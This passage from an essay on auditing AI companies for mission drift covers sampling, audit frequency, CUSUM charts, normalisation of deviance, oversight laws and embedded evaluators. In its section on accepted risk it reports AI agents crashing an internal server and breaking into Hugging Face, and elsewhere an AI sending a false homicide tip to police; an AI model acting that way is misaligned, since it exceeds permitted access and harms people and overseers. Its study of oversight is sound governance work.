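Settlements eliminated almost all of these penalties within a year. Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025), from a property news service, reported that the OCC came under new leadership in February and settled with both auditors in April. Julian agreed to pay $100,000 and McLinko $50,000, and neither admitted wrongdoing. The OCC also issued cease and desist orders against both. It later settled with Russ Anderson for no money, according to *OCC settles its last remaining Wells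 Fargo case for $0*, another *American Banker* report.

The settlements ended the auditors' appeals before a court could decide whether the auditors were at fault. The settlements also make it harder to say that the law punishes auditors who miss serious wrongdoing. The two men paid less than 2% of their original fines, but Julian spent more than five years fighting the case and said he had been pushed into early retirement at 58. An auditor at another bank might decide to look harder for misconduct, or to find a safer job.

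Wells Fargo is probably a better guide to mission drift than WorldCom, where a few people hid false accounting entries that nobody could defend. Wells Fargo set its sales targets openly, and many of the people who enforced them thought they were good business. Auditors at an AI company could miss similar drift if they checked that managers had properly approved each shortened safety test but didn't ask why so many teams wanted one.

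### What makes compliance programmes work

Wells Fargo's hotline and investigators would have looked reasonable on paper. The US Justice Department tries to look beyond that when it decides how to treat a company that has broken the law. In its guidance, as revised in 2024, it tells prosecutors to ask whether a compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice.

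Prosecutors ask whether compliance staff can go directly to the board and get the data they need, and whether pay rewards people who follow the rules. They also ask whether the company has looked for the root causes of past misconduct, which Wells Fargo's auditors had not done. The department does not treat every offence as proof that a programme failed, since even a good programme will miss some misconduct.

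A mission auditor could usefully ask whether each commitment was sensibly written, whether the people responsible for it could say no to a product team, and whether anyone had ever changed a decision because of it. If nobody had, the auditor would need to find out whether every decision had complied from the start or whether staff had ignored the commitment.

Evidence that compliance programmes change conduct is weaker than their popularity suggests. In ACFE's survey, organisations with fraud awareness training had only about 1.2 times as many employee tips per case as those without, after allowing for how common training was. ACFE says trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations trained their employees, so most whistleblowers would have had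 training even if it made no difference.

ACFE's figures on codes of conduct are also hard to interpret. Organisations with a code had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $200,000 for those without one. But 95% of larger organisations had a code, while 57% of those with fewer than 100 employees did. Larger organisations were also more likely to have every other control in the survey, so a code may only be a sign that an organisation takes many precautions.

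Giving people more responsibility for detecting fraud, or rewarding them for reporting it, may expose more of it. Dyck and colleagues found that external auditors' share of exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard in 2002 gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. The Enron and WorldCom scandals had also frightened auditors, so the standard may not explain the whole increase. In healthcare, where employees who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. By contrast, the researchers found no sign that a 2002 law protecting whistleblowers led employees to expose more fraud.

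### What carries over to a mission audit

Financial auditors find only a small share of frauds despite having advantages that a mission auditor would mostly lack.

| What helps a financial auditor | Nearest equivalent in a mission audit |
|---|---|
| Double-entry records, in which every transaction appears in at least two accounts | Computing logs and staff time, which must add up to a known total |
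| Accounting standards that apply to many companies | The company's own commitments, which it can rewrite |
| Bank statements and other evidence from outsiders | Customers' access records and outside tests of models |
| Legal liability for false accounts and careless audits | Little, unless the company misleads investors or breaks a specific law |

Double-entry records make it hard to hide a transaction completely. When WorldCom's accountants removed costs from expenses, they had to put them somewhere else, and Morse found them among the assets. A company's priorities are not recorded this way. In the audit of computing power, for example, the logs could not show experiments that researchers had stopped requesting.

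Financial auditors can also check a company's cash records with its bank, but nobody outside an AI company can confirm how much it has benefited humanity. A mission auditor could come closest by tracking limited, measurable resources. If managers took computing power from safety research, it must have gone to another project or stood idle, so an auditor who accounted for all the company's computing power would find the difference. Companies therefore have good reason to express some commitments as shares of computing power, staff or money.

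Mission auditors would have one advantage over financial auditors because AI companies often weaken commitments in public, by issuing new versions of their policies. By contrast, people tried to conceal 89% of the frauds in ACFE's survey. When a change is public, the auditor only has to judge whether it matters, though accounting records would be little help with that.

Some practices from financial auditing would still be useful. Tips expose far more frauds than audits do, so mission auditors should spend much of their time following up staff concerns instead of only working through an annual plan. They should also have direct, read-only access to important records. Morse might never have found WorldCom's transfers if he had needed permission to look from the people who made them.

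Some audits should come without warning. In ACFE's survey, frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organisations that used surprise audits and 16 months at those that did not. Better-run organisations may be more likely to use surprise audits, so the difference does not prove that they work. But they would cost an AI company little and give managers less time to relabel projects or complete missing forms.

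A board should also be careful not to read too much into a clean report. Suppose directors put the chance that their company has seriously drifted at 30%, and their auditors detect serious drift one time in three and never raise a false alarm. That detection rate is generous, since it matches the estimated share of frauds that anyone exposes, not just auditors. In 100 such companies, 30 would have drifted and the auditors would catch 10 of them. The other 90 would get clean reports, though 20 of them would have drifted. A clean report should therefore lower the directors' estimate only from 30% to about 22%.

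## Whether an audit can catch gradual drift in time

A mission audit helps a board only if it finds drift before the drift becomes *severe*, meaning that reversing it would be very difficult or that the people able to reverse it have left. A developer that gives its safety team too little computing power can correct this the next quarter. But if the team's best researchers resign in the meantime, giving the team more computing power will not recover their knowledge.

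*Sudden drift* happens in one large decision. A board might drop a promise to pause dangerous work, or sign a ten-year contract that the company can pay for only by selling far more than planned. People notice such a decision, but it may be irreversible once made, so even a monthly audit would come too late. The board could require managers to tell the auditor before they make any commitment above a certain size. She would check that directors had the relevant facts, including objections from safety staff, but leave the decision to them, since she could not later audit a decision she had approved.

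Gradual drift comes from many small decisions, each with a plausible reason, like the swimming pool's cuts to free lessons. The company usually has time to reverse it, but no single step looks important enough to stop. Whether auditors catch it in time depends partly on arithmetic and partly on whether they recognise the decisions as drift.

### How many files to check

If a share *p* of decisions breaches a commitment, and the auditor checks a random sample of *n* files, her chance of finding at least one breach is:

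*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose managers improperly waive a required review in 2% of cases. An auditor who checks the files for 60 randomly chosen cases has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of these breaches. She would need to check 149 files to raise that chance to 95%. In general, if a share p of files contain a breach, the chance that all n files in a sample are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of decisions in breach | Chance of finding one in 60 files | Files needed for a 95% chance |
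|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 598 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |

Gradual drift is therefore hardest to find early, when it would be easiest to reverse. A sample of 60 files would probably include no breaches at first, and by the time it was almost certain to include one, breaches would be ten times as common. Even then, the auditor might find only two or three, which managers could call isolated mistakes.

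The formula assumes that the auditor picks files at random from a large number and recognises every breach she sees. If she recognised only half of them, her chance of finding one at the 2% rate would fall from 70% to 45%. Auditors also often choose what to inspect instead of sampling at random. In *The process safety audit*, Allford reports that most of the large multinationals with hazardous plants in one survey left the choice to the audit team, and warns that auditors may look where they have found faults before or notice whatever is most conspicuous.

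Sampling matters much less for the largest decisions, such as major contracts and changes to the safety framework, because an auditor can examine all of them. Any error would then be one of judgement. She could read every page about a contract and still wrongly conclude that it served the mission. A second opinion from someone who doubts the company's strategy would help more than additional files.

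### How long drift would go unnoticed

Suppose audits take place every *T* months, each has a chance *q* of detecting the drift, and a report takes *L* months to reach the board. The average time between the start of the drift and the board hearing about it is:

*T/2 + T(1 − q)/q + L*

Drift can begin at any point between two audits, so it runs for an average of T/2 before the next audit, where T is the time between audits. If each audit has probability q of detecting the drift, an average of (1 − q)/q audits miss it before one succeeds, and each miss adds another T to the delay.

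If each audit has a 70% chance of detecting drift and reports take two months, the board would be warned an average of about 13 months after the drift begins with yearly audits, and 5 months with quarterly ones. If the drift became severe after 18 months, yearly audits would have a 77% chance of warning the board in time, and quarterly audits would have a chance of more than 99%.

That comparison overstates the benefit of quarterly audits because it assumes that each is as thorough as a yearly one, which would take four times as much work. Auditors with no extra time might split a yearly sample of 60 files into four samples of 15. Each quarterly audit would then have only a 26% chance of finding a breach at the 2% rate, and the average delay would be about 12 months, just one month shorter than with yearly audits.

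The formula also holds only if each audit has an independent chance of finding the drift. But a 70% success rate could instead mean that the auditors' method catches the same 70% of drifts every time and misses the rest, however often they repeat it. Different auditors can also miss the same problems. Gyenes, in a paper on safety audits, describes a chemical plant where the company's own auditors and an outside team both missed the flaws that led to a major incident. Changing the method between audits might therefore catch more drift than adding audits.

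Nobody has measured *q* for a mission audit, but it would probably start low and rise as the drift became more obvious. If *q* were one in three, roughly the share of corporate frauds that are ever discovered, a board relying on yearly audits would wait 32 months on average for a warning.

### How often to audit

Across industries, companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two to three years, according to Gomez and colleagues. Quarterly audits are rare even in dangerous industries, because each one can take several weeks and distracts the staff who answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues would mostly reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas or for the period after a serious incident.

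AI companies may change too quickly for yearly audits. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major model came out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would have covered about three releases. Quarterly audits would roughly keep up with that pace, but a company that released models faster could still put out several between audits. Staff numbers can change quickly too. Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and Gomez and colleagues warn that new teams may depart from established procedures long before the next yearly audit.

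Auditors need not examine everything at every release. A company's charter and board structure change slowly, so a yearly audit is probably enough for them. Managers may reconsider tests and waivers at every release, so auditors should check each release soon afterward. They could check staffing and computing shares quarterly. The yearly audit could then focus on whether the small changes together still served the mission.

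The audit plan can also go out of date. Professional standards require auditors to reassess risks at least once a year, and the guidance recommends a review every quarter. Gomez and colleagues show why with an example from Anthropic. In August 2025, the company reported that humans were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Auditors who had ranked the company's risks that summer would have needed to revise their ranking within months.

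Auditors should therefore keep some time free for unplanned reviews. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance. A mission auditor could start one when an important indicator changed, without waiting for the next yearly audit.

### Adding up small changes

Many companies would set a fixed limit for an indicator and investigate if, for example, more than 15% of safety reviews in a quarter were late or waived. A fixed limit catches sudden jumps but can miss a slow rise. A *cumulative-sum chart* keeps a running total of small excesses. Factories have long used these charts, and *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) describes detecting gradual shifts as their main use. ISO's international standard *Control charts* also covers business indicators and yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a review was on time.

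Each quarter, the auditor calculates:

*S = max(0, previous S + x − k)*

Here *x* is the latest percentage of late or waived reviews, and *k* is an allowance slightly above the normal rate. *S* grows when *x* is above *k* and shrinks when *x* is below it. *S* never falls below zero, so years of good conduct cannot offset a later decline.

Suppose the rate was 6% when the board approved the chart. The auditor sets the allowance at 7% and decides to investigate if *S* rises above 8.

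| Quarter | Late or waived reviews | Excess over 7% | Running total *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9% | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 11% | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 12% | 5 | 12 |

The alarm goes off in the fifth quarter. The 15% limit never triggers, although the rate has doubled.

Such charts can also raise false alarms, because late reviews sometimes bunch together by chance. Statisticians measure how often this happens with the *average run length*, which the software maker JMP's guide *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the average number of observations before an alarm. If a company held 30 reviews a quarter and its true rate stayed at 6%, this chart would give a false alarm about once every three and a half years. An auditor who tracked 20 similar indicators would get about six false alarms a year, and managers might learn to ignore them. A higher alarm level would produce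 fewer false alarms but delay real warnings. The auditor should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, and base any finding on the answers.

The allowance must also stay fixed. Suppose managers persuaded the auditor to reset it every quarter to one point above the previous quarter's rate, on the grounds that the business had changed. In the example above, the running total would never exceed 2, and the rate would double without setting off an alarm. As with any change to the criteria, the board should see the results under both the old baseline and the new one.

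### How organisations get used to danger

People also reset their own baselines, often without noticing. In January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that cold could stop the rubber seals from containing hot gas and advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and *Challenger* took off at 36°F (2°C).

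The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster as a probable case of misconduct, in which managers had knowingly broken the rules. After reading the official records, she concluded that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making process, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. Engineers knew the seals were a problem, but their fixes seemed to work and the shuttle kept returning. After each warning sign, officials reviewed the evidence and accepted the risk, and they started the next review from the standard they had accepted in the last one.

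In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. An auditor who checked only whether NASA had followed its procedures would have found that it had. To see the drift, she would have had to compare the damage NASA accepted in 1986 with the much stricter standard it started from in the 1970s.

The problem recurred even though it was known. In 2003, seven more astronauts died when the shuttle *Columbia* broke up, after foam struck its wing during launch. Vaughan served on the investigation board, whose findings were similar to those about *Challenger*. Two disasters at one agency cannot show how often normalisation leads to serious harm, since many organisations probably relax standards without having an accident.

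An AI developer could drift in the same way. If it shortened a safety test and saw no harm after three releases, its staff might feel reassured, although three releases would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. The next proposal to shorten the test would then seem less dangerous than the last.

Some experiments suggest that people who watch for misconduct also adjust to gradual change. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports four laboratory studies in which participants were asked to catch cheating. They were less likely to criticise behaviour that worsened gradually than behaviour that worsened all at once. This evidence needs caution because doubts have since arisen about Gino's work. After they arose, researchers set up Many Co-Authors, a website that records who handled the data in her papers, including this one.

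Other researchers studied the people doing the cheating. Participants cheated at twice the rate when opportunities to cheat started small and gradually grew, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. Neither study tested professional auditors, but both support comparing current conduct with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous year.

### What safety auditors missed before accidents

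Industrial accidents offer more realistic evidence, because investigators sometimes examine what auditors had found beforehand. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, searched 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what audits could have done but did not. They identified nine kinds of failure. Among other things, auditors misjudged how serious threats were, responded inadequately as known problems got worse, and concentrated on paperwork at the expense of operations. Some audits failed "silently", meaning that auditors missed a threat while praising the company's performance.

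After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that auditors there had mainly verified that the required management systems existed. They did not appear to have checked whether those systems made the refinery safer. British regulators reached a similar conclusion about the Buncefield fuel depot, which caught fire later that year. Allford concludes that companies are more willing to check whether they do what they say than whether they do what they should. A mission audit limited to finding breaches would have the same weakness.

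BP's auditors caught some problems. The company's chief executive had ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries, and the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) lists internal safety audits among the documents that describe the effects of such cuts. But BP failed to follow up on safety deficiencies until they were fixed, according to the Department of Energy's *Safety Culture Weakness Cited in BP Accident* (2007).

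An earlier paper by Hutchinson and colleagues, "Audit masquerade", examined audits at one large organisation before any disaster had happened. It studied 327 corrective actions that followed from audits and found only a weak connection with physical safety improvements, as the podcast The Safety of Work reports. In an interview with Kell, *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety*, Hutchinson explained that the auditors were good at finding out whether a plan existed and whether someone had signed it recently, but almost never examined the direct sources of harm. To assess the danger of vehicles hitting workers, for example, they read the vehicle management plan and did not look at how people worked around the vehicles.

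Hutchinson also described the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010. The mine had a ventilation plan that appeared to follow the best international standards but could not work in practice. A manager who knew about the plan might have worried less about gas than one who had no plan. A well-written safety framework could give an AI company's directors the same false comfort. To avoid adding to it, a mission auditor would need to watch testers at work and ask whether they had enough time and access to find a dangerous ability.

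This research cannot show how often audits fail. Accident reports leave out the accidents that audits prevented, and their writers already know which warnings mattered. Of the thousands of reports Hutchinson looked through, only about 58 used the word "audit", and he could not tell whether audits had played a part in the rest. He told Kell that audits probably do more good than harm, though not always in the way companies expect.

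Auditors also told Hutchinson that some companies stage site visits, even stopping work on the day. One company in Allford's survey gave its sites only 24 hours' notice. An AI company would find it harder to fake a year of server logs than to stage a site visit, but its managers could still choose which researchers the auditors met or coach those researchers beforehand.

### Automated monitoring

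Software can check some records constantly, which cuts the interval between audits to almost zero. The delay formula is then left with only *L*, the time a warning takes to reach the board. Gomez and colleagues say that this *continuous auditing* can find problems as they arise and spare staff repeated requests for documents. It also requires money and specialist engineers, and it collects large amounts of sensitive data in one place. Someone must audit the monitoring software too. Gomez and colleagues consider continuous auditing the least mature of the options they compare.

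In a mission audit, simple software could compare approval and release dates, count waivers and track computing power. An AI tool could compare every version of a safety framework and list each promise that had become weaker, or find warnings that were in a draft board paper but not in the final version. An auditor could check these results against the original text, which would limit the damage from the tool's mistakes, but she would need another way to look for changes it had missed.

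Asking an AI tool to search staff messages for signs of drift would be much less reliable. Suppose 20 messages in a million revealed a serious problem, and the tool flagged 90% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 18 messages that revealed a problem and about 1,000 that didn't, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be useful. Auditors would have to read private conversations among hundreds of innocent employees to find the few that mattered.

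The tool might also miss drift, as people do, if its baseline came from recent records, because last year's lowered standards would then count as normal. The auditors would need to give it a fixed baseline of original commitments and examples of past conduct. An AI company would probably want to use its own model to keep its records away from rivals, but the people under audit could then influence how the tool behaved. The auditors should therefore test it regularly with invented cases that managers have not seen.

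Monitoring could also make staff less candid. *Culture follows structure*, by England's health safety investigators, HSSIB, argues that when the conditions for speaking up are missing, silence is "a rational adaptation to the environment". Hummerdal, in *Safety Audits Differently*, reports concerns that even ordinary audits can damage trust and encourage people to present an acceptable picture of their work. Neither source measured the effect of software that reads messages. But employees who knew about it would have reason to have frank conversations elsewhere, and the written record would then understate their concerns as they became more worried.

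A tool that scares away tips could make auditors miss more problems than it helps them find, because tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey. If mission problems came to light in similar proportions, a tool that found 10 more problems in every 100 but scared away a third of the tips would leave the board worse off, because those tips would have exposed about 14.

A company can avoid much of this danger by monitoring decisions instead of people. Software could continuously track release dates, waivers, budgets and policy changes. Auditors could search private messages only if they had a specific allegation and the audit committee approved the search. The company should tell its staff these rules, so that an engineer who wants to report a problem knows what the software can read.

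## What happens after a finding

An auditor who finds drift in time still has to get someone to act. In the earlier example of 14 releases, engineers retrained one model after its safety tests and released the new version without repeating the tests. Suppose the auditor discovers this while customers are still using that version. She cannot withdraw it herself, because auditors do not make decisions they would later have to audit. She has to put the finding in a draft, get a response from managers, take both to a committee of directors, check that the company meets the committee's deadline, and test whether the remedy worked. If a finding had a 90% chance of getting through each of those five steps, it would have a 59% chance of getting through all of them.

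### From draft to deadline

A draft finding might begin: "Customers have been using an untested version of the model since March 3." Because the danger is current, the auditor tells the committee's chair the same day, without waiting out the two weeks managers have to reply. The managers correct any errors in the draft and propose a remedy, such as testing the new version within ten days. The committee decides whether the remedy is enough, names an executive to carry it out and sets a deadline. After the deadline, the auditor checks the logs again, and the committee decides whom else to tell.

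Managers may try to reword the draft. If the auditor found that customers were using an untested model, managers might propose "The company has an opportunity to strengthen version control." That is true, but a busy director would not learn from it that customers were using an untested model. The auditor should accept corrections of fact, keep the sentence that describes what happened, and print the managers' wording beside it.

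A company lawyer may also offer to run the investigation so that attorney-client privilege covers it, and then advise against showing the report to outsiders. At Anthropic, those outsiders could include the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is legally separate from the company. In American law, the privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Auditors can therefore write their own factual report and leave the lawyers to advise separately on the company's liability. However, an opponent in court could demand the factual report.

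Managers can also agree with a finding but accept the risk. They are often entitled to, since running a business means taking risks. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, a chief audit executive who thinks managers have accepted too much risk must raise it with them and then, if they do not resolve it, with the board. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy for complying with Californian and European rules, OpenAI documents why it accepts a risk from a model and the foreseeable conditions under which that reason might no longer hold. This practice is worth copying, and a mission auditor could check those conditions every quarter.

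Staff sometimes accept a risk without recognising how big a decision they have made. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes such a case. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the company's AI agents to an ongoing test, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests on July 7, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the directors responsible for safety about the earlier warnings.

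Repeated extensions are harder to notice, because each one is short. If managers get 60 days to fix a problem and then three extensions of 60 days, the problem lasts 240 days. A company that releases a major model every 110 days would release two more in that time. The professional standards require auditors to get an explanation for a missed deadline, and the chief audit executive must judge whether the delay amounts to accepting the risk. A board could go further by letting managers grant themselves one extension and requiring a committee vote for any more. The committee should see the original deadline each time, since directors who see only the latest one may think the work is nearly on schedule.

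### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, executives decide first. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards for a model, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee may require safeguards or halt a release even when a model falls within the company's own risk limits. OpenAI also agreed to a contract that effectively gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety and security actions. On those issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.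 The committee's chair can attend all of the company's board meetings and must receive any safety information the board receives.

The committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had objected. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A mission audit team that reported to the committee would fill much of that gap.

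The committee's powers are less clear when a finding does not concern a model. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security". The phrase plainly covers an untested model. It might cover computing power diverted from safety research, but it probably does not cover private lobbying against the company's public position. To act on such a finding, the Foundation would have to persuade the company's directors or replace them.

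Anthropic's trust can also replace directors, but it has no published power to halt a release. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who decides day-to-day questions such as whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas specialist, told him he had not seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. If the trustees received the finding about the retrained model, they could either press the directors to act or remove some of them. Removing a director would take too long to protect anyone from that model, and the decision might still lie with the chief executive.

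Before anything went wrong, a board at either company could adopt a rule that when an auditor reports a missing safety test, the company withdraws the version within 48 hours unless the chief executive signs a written reason to keep it. The directors would receive that reason the same day. The auditor would report the missing test but would not decide what to do about it. A mistaken report could leave customers without a product for several days, so the rule should apply only to findings that logs can confirm or refute, not to opinions about the mission.

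### What the law requires

Several new laws and codes bear on internal audits, but nearly all of them concern safety alone.

| Rule | What it adds | Does it reach the mission? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, commitment 8 | Someone must give the board assurance about how the company manages its gravest risks | No, only safety and security risks |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 15 days | No |
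| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | No |
| OpenAI's memorandum with California | Yearly public reports on progress toward the mission | Yes, but only for OpenAI |

Commitment 8 of the EU code comes closest to requiring an internal audit team, and Gomez and colleagues wrote their proposals partly to show how a company could meet it. The code lists a chief audit executive among the people who could be responsible for assurance. However, the code binds only companies that sign it, and the assurance covers what the EU calls systemic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control over a model. A company could meet the commitment even if its auditors ignored pay, lobbying and commercial contracts.

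Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty, so an audit finding of such a breach may also be evidence of an offence. That gives managers more reason to fix the problem and lawyers more reason to control the report.

New York's RAISE Act could disrupt the audit timetable because it gives companies three days to report an incident to the state. The Paypers, a payments news service, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An auditor who found an unreported incident could not give managers two weeks to comment on it. She would need to alert the legal and safety teams at once and finish her own report later.

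Illinois's law is the first state law in the US to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The outside auditors will probably want to see the internal team's findings and which of them remain open. Their review would make it riskier for managers to let a safety finding lapse, but it wouldn't affect findings about the company's commercial direction.

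These laws penalise companies that break their published frameworks, which also gives companies a reason to promise less in them. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one framework for legal compliance and another that they describe as going further. The coalition Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's two frameworks. The voluntary one requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the coalition found no such promise in the legal one. The voluntary one also provides for outside testing, whereas under the legal one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". On its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework as its means of complying with SB 53.

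OpenAI's explanation is reasonable, since a company that experiments with stricter rules than the law requires may not want every experiment to become a legal duty. But it leaves the auditor with two kinds of finding. A breach of the legal framework may bring a fine, while a breach of a voluntary promise has consequences only if the board imposes them. Mission auditors would be most useful in checking the voluntary promises, which nobody else is likely to enforce. The board should judge a breach by the harm it could do, not by the size of the fine.

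Some questions about the mission fall outside all of these rules. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then argued in August 2026 that the law should go further. One expert told the magazine that tougher rules might prevent a catastrophe but could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. A mission auditor would want to know what reasons executives gave each other both times, but no safety law requires the company to tell her.

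The federal government has mostly left companies to supervise themselves, but it has begun to insist on disclosure. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House said that reporting security incidents and remedying any harm was "not optional" for companies (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

### When someone blocks the audit

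If managers suppress a finding, an employee who knows about it may be the only person able to raise it again. Anthropic lists three channels for its staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An engineer could use the anonymous channel to report the retrained model, but the list includes no anonymous channel for a policy researcher who thinks the company's lobbying contradicts its mission.

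SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings about catastrophic risks and breaches of the law. The company must update the person who raised a concern every month, and must share concerns and its responses with officers and directors at least every quarter, so managers cannot lawfully keep safety staff's concerns from the board. If the person accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company need not share the concern with the accused, which matters at a company whose chief executive is a director.

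The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An auditor who reviewed safety tests might qualify, but the commercial specialist on her team probably would not. The concern must also involve a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, so this law might not protect an employee who makes a well-founded complaint about mission drift.

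Auditors at a listed company can also report to the Securities and Exchange Commission if the company has misled investors, for instance by describing safety practices in its prospectus that it did not follow. The commission pays rewards for tips that lead to large penalties. Under its rules, internal auditors can usually collect a reward only if they reported the problem inside the company and then waited 120 days. The wait gives the board a chance to act first, but it is longer than the interval between major models.

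A company could close much of the gap with a contract that promises not to punish anyone who raises a mission concern in good faith, and that lets staff take the concern to the trust or to the Foundation's committee if the auditors have not answered within 30 days. The auditors should not be the only channel, because some complaints will be that the auditors gave in.

### Who checks the auditors

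Internal auditors need checking too. Professional standards require an outside assessment every five years, but it mainly tests whether a team follows those standards, and a team can follow them all and still miss drift. The assessor could learn more by choosing ten findings the team had marked as fixed and testing whether the fixes worked. AI companies should have this test done at least every two years.

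Outside researchers who already work inside the companies could provide another check. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer they assess. Six METR employees have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

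OpenAI followed in November with pilots involving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, agrees that its own access is below employee level. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit in which OpenAI approves the visitors, decides whether to grant any further access they request, and bars them from publishing results about models it uses only internally.

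Under the same agreement, the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings without redactions. Transluce must first raise any dispute about access with its contact at OpenAI, but it can take unresolved disputes to the committee. Every mission auditor should have these protections. If OpenAI's head of internal audit lacks them, she has a weaker route to the directors than an outsider on a six-week visit.

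These evaluators mostly study whether models deceive people or evade control, and whether the company's tests would detect this. They do not judge whether the company serves its mission, but where their work overlaps with the internal auditors', a board could compare the two sets of conclusions. There is some precedent for outsiders seeing internal reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, drew on five passages missing from the public version and a draft of the company's own review. If outside evaluators found that a safety test was worthless after the internal auditors had approved it, the board would have good reason to recheck the auditors' other work.

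A company that ignores its internal auditors can also ignore outside evaluators, although the evaluators can usually tell the public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) that describe how much readers can trust an outside audit. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The audits would cover safety decisions and the internal use of models as well as products, but auditors would check safety and security claims, not the mission.

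Internal auditors could also assign a level of assurance to each of their conclusions, but an opinion about the mission would remain uncertain at any level, no matter how much access the auditors had.

### Publication and candour

If a company published every audit report in full, outsiders could see when the board ignored a warning. But staff would also know that anything they told an auditor might end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The researcher who explained that her team had stopped asking for computing power might have said nothing. Auditors might also soften their language because a harsh sentence could move the share price. Complete secrecy protects those conversations but leaves the board alone to decide how to respond, and the board may have approved the decisions the audit criticises.

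The terms evaluators have negotiated suggest a compromise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's agreement, which lets OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The confirmation rule may keep rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can reveal.

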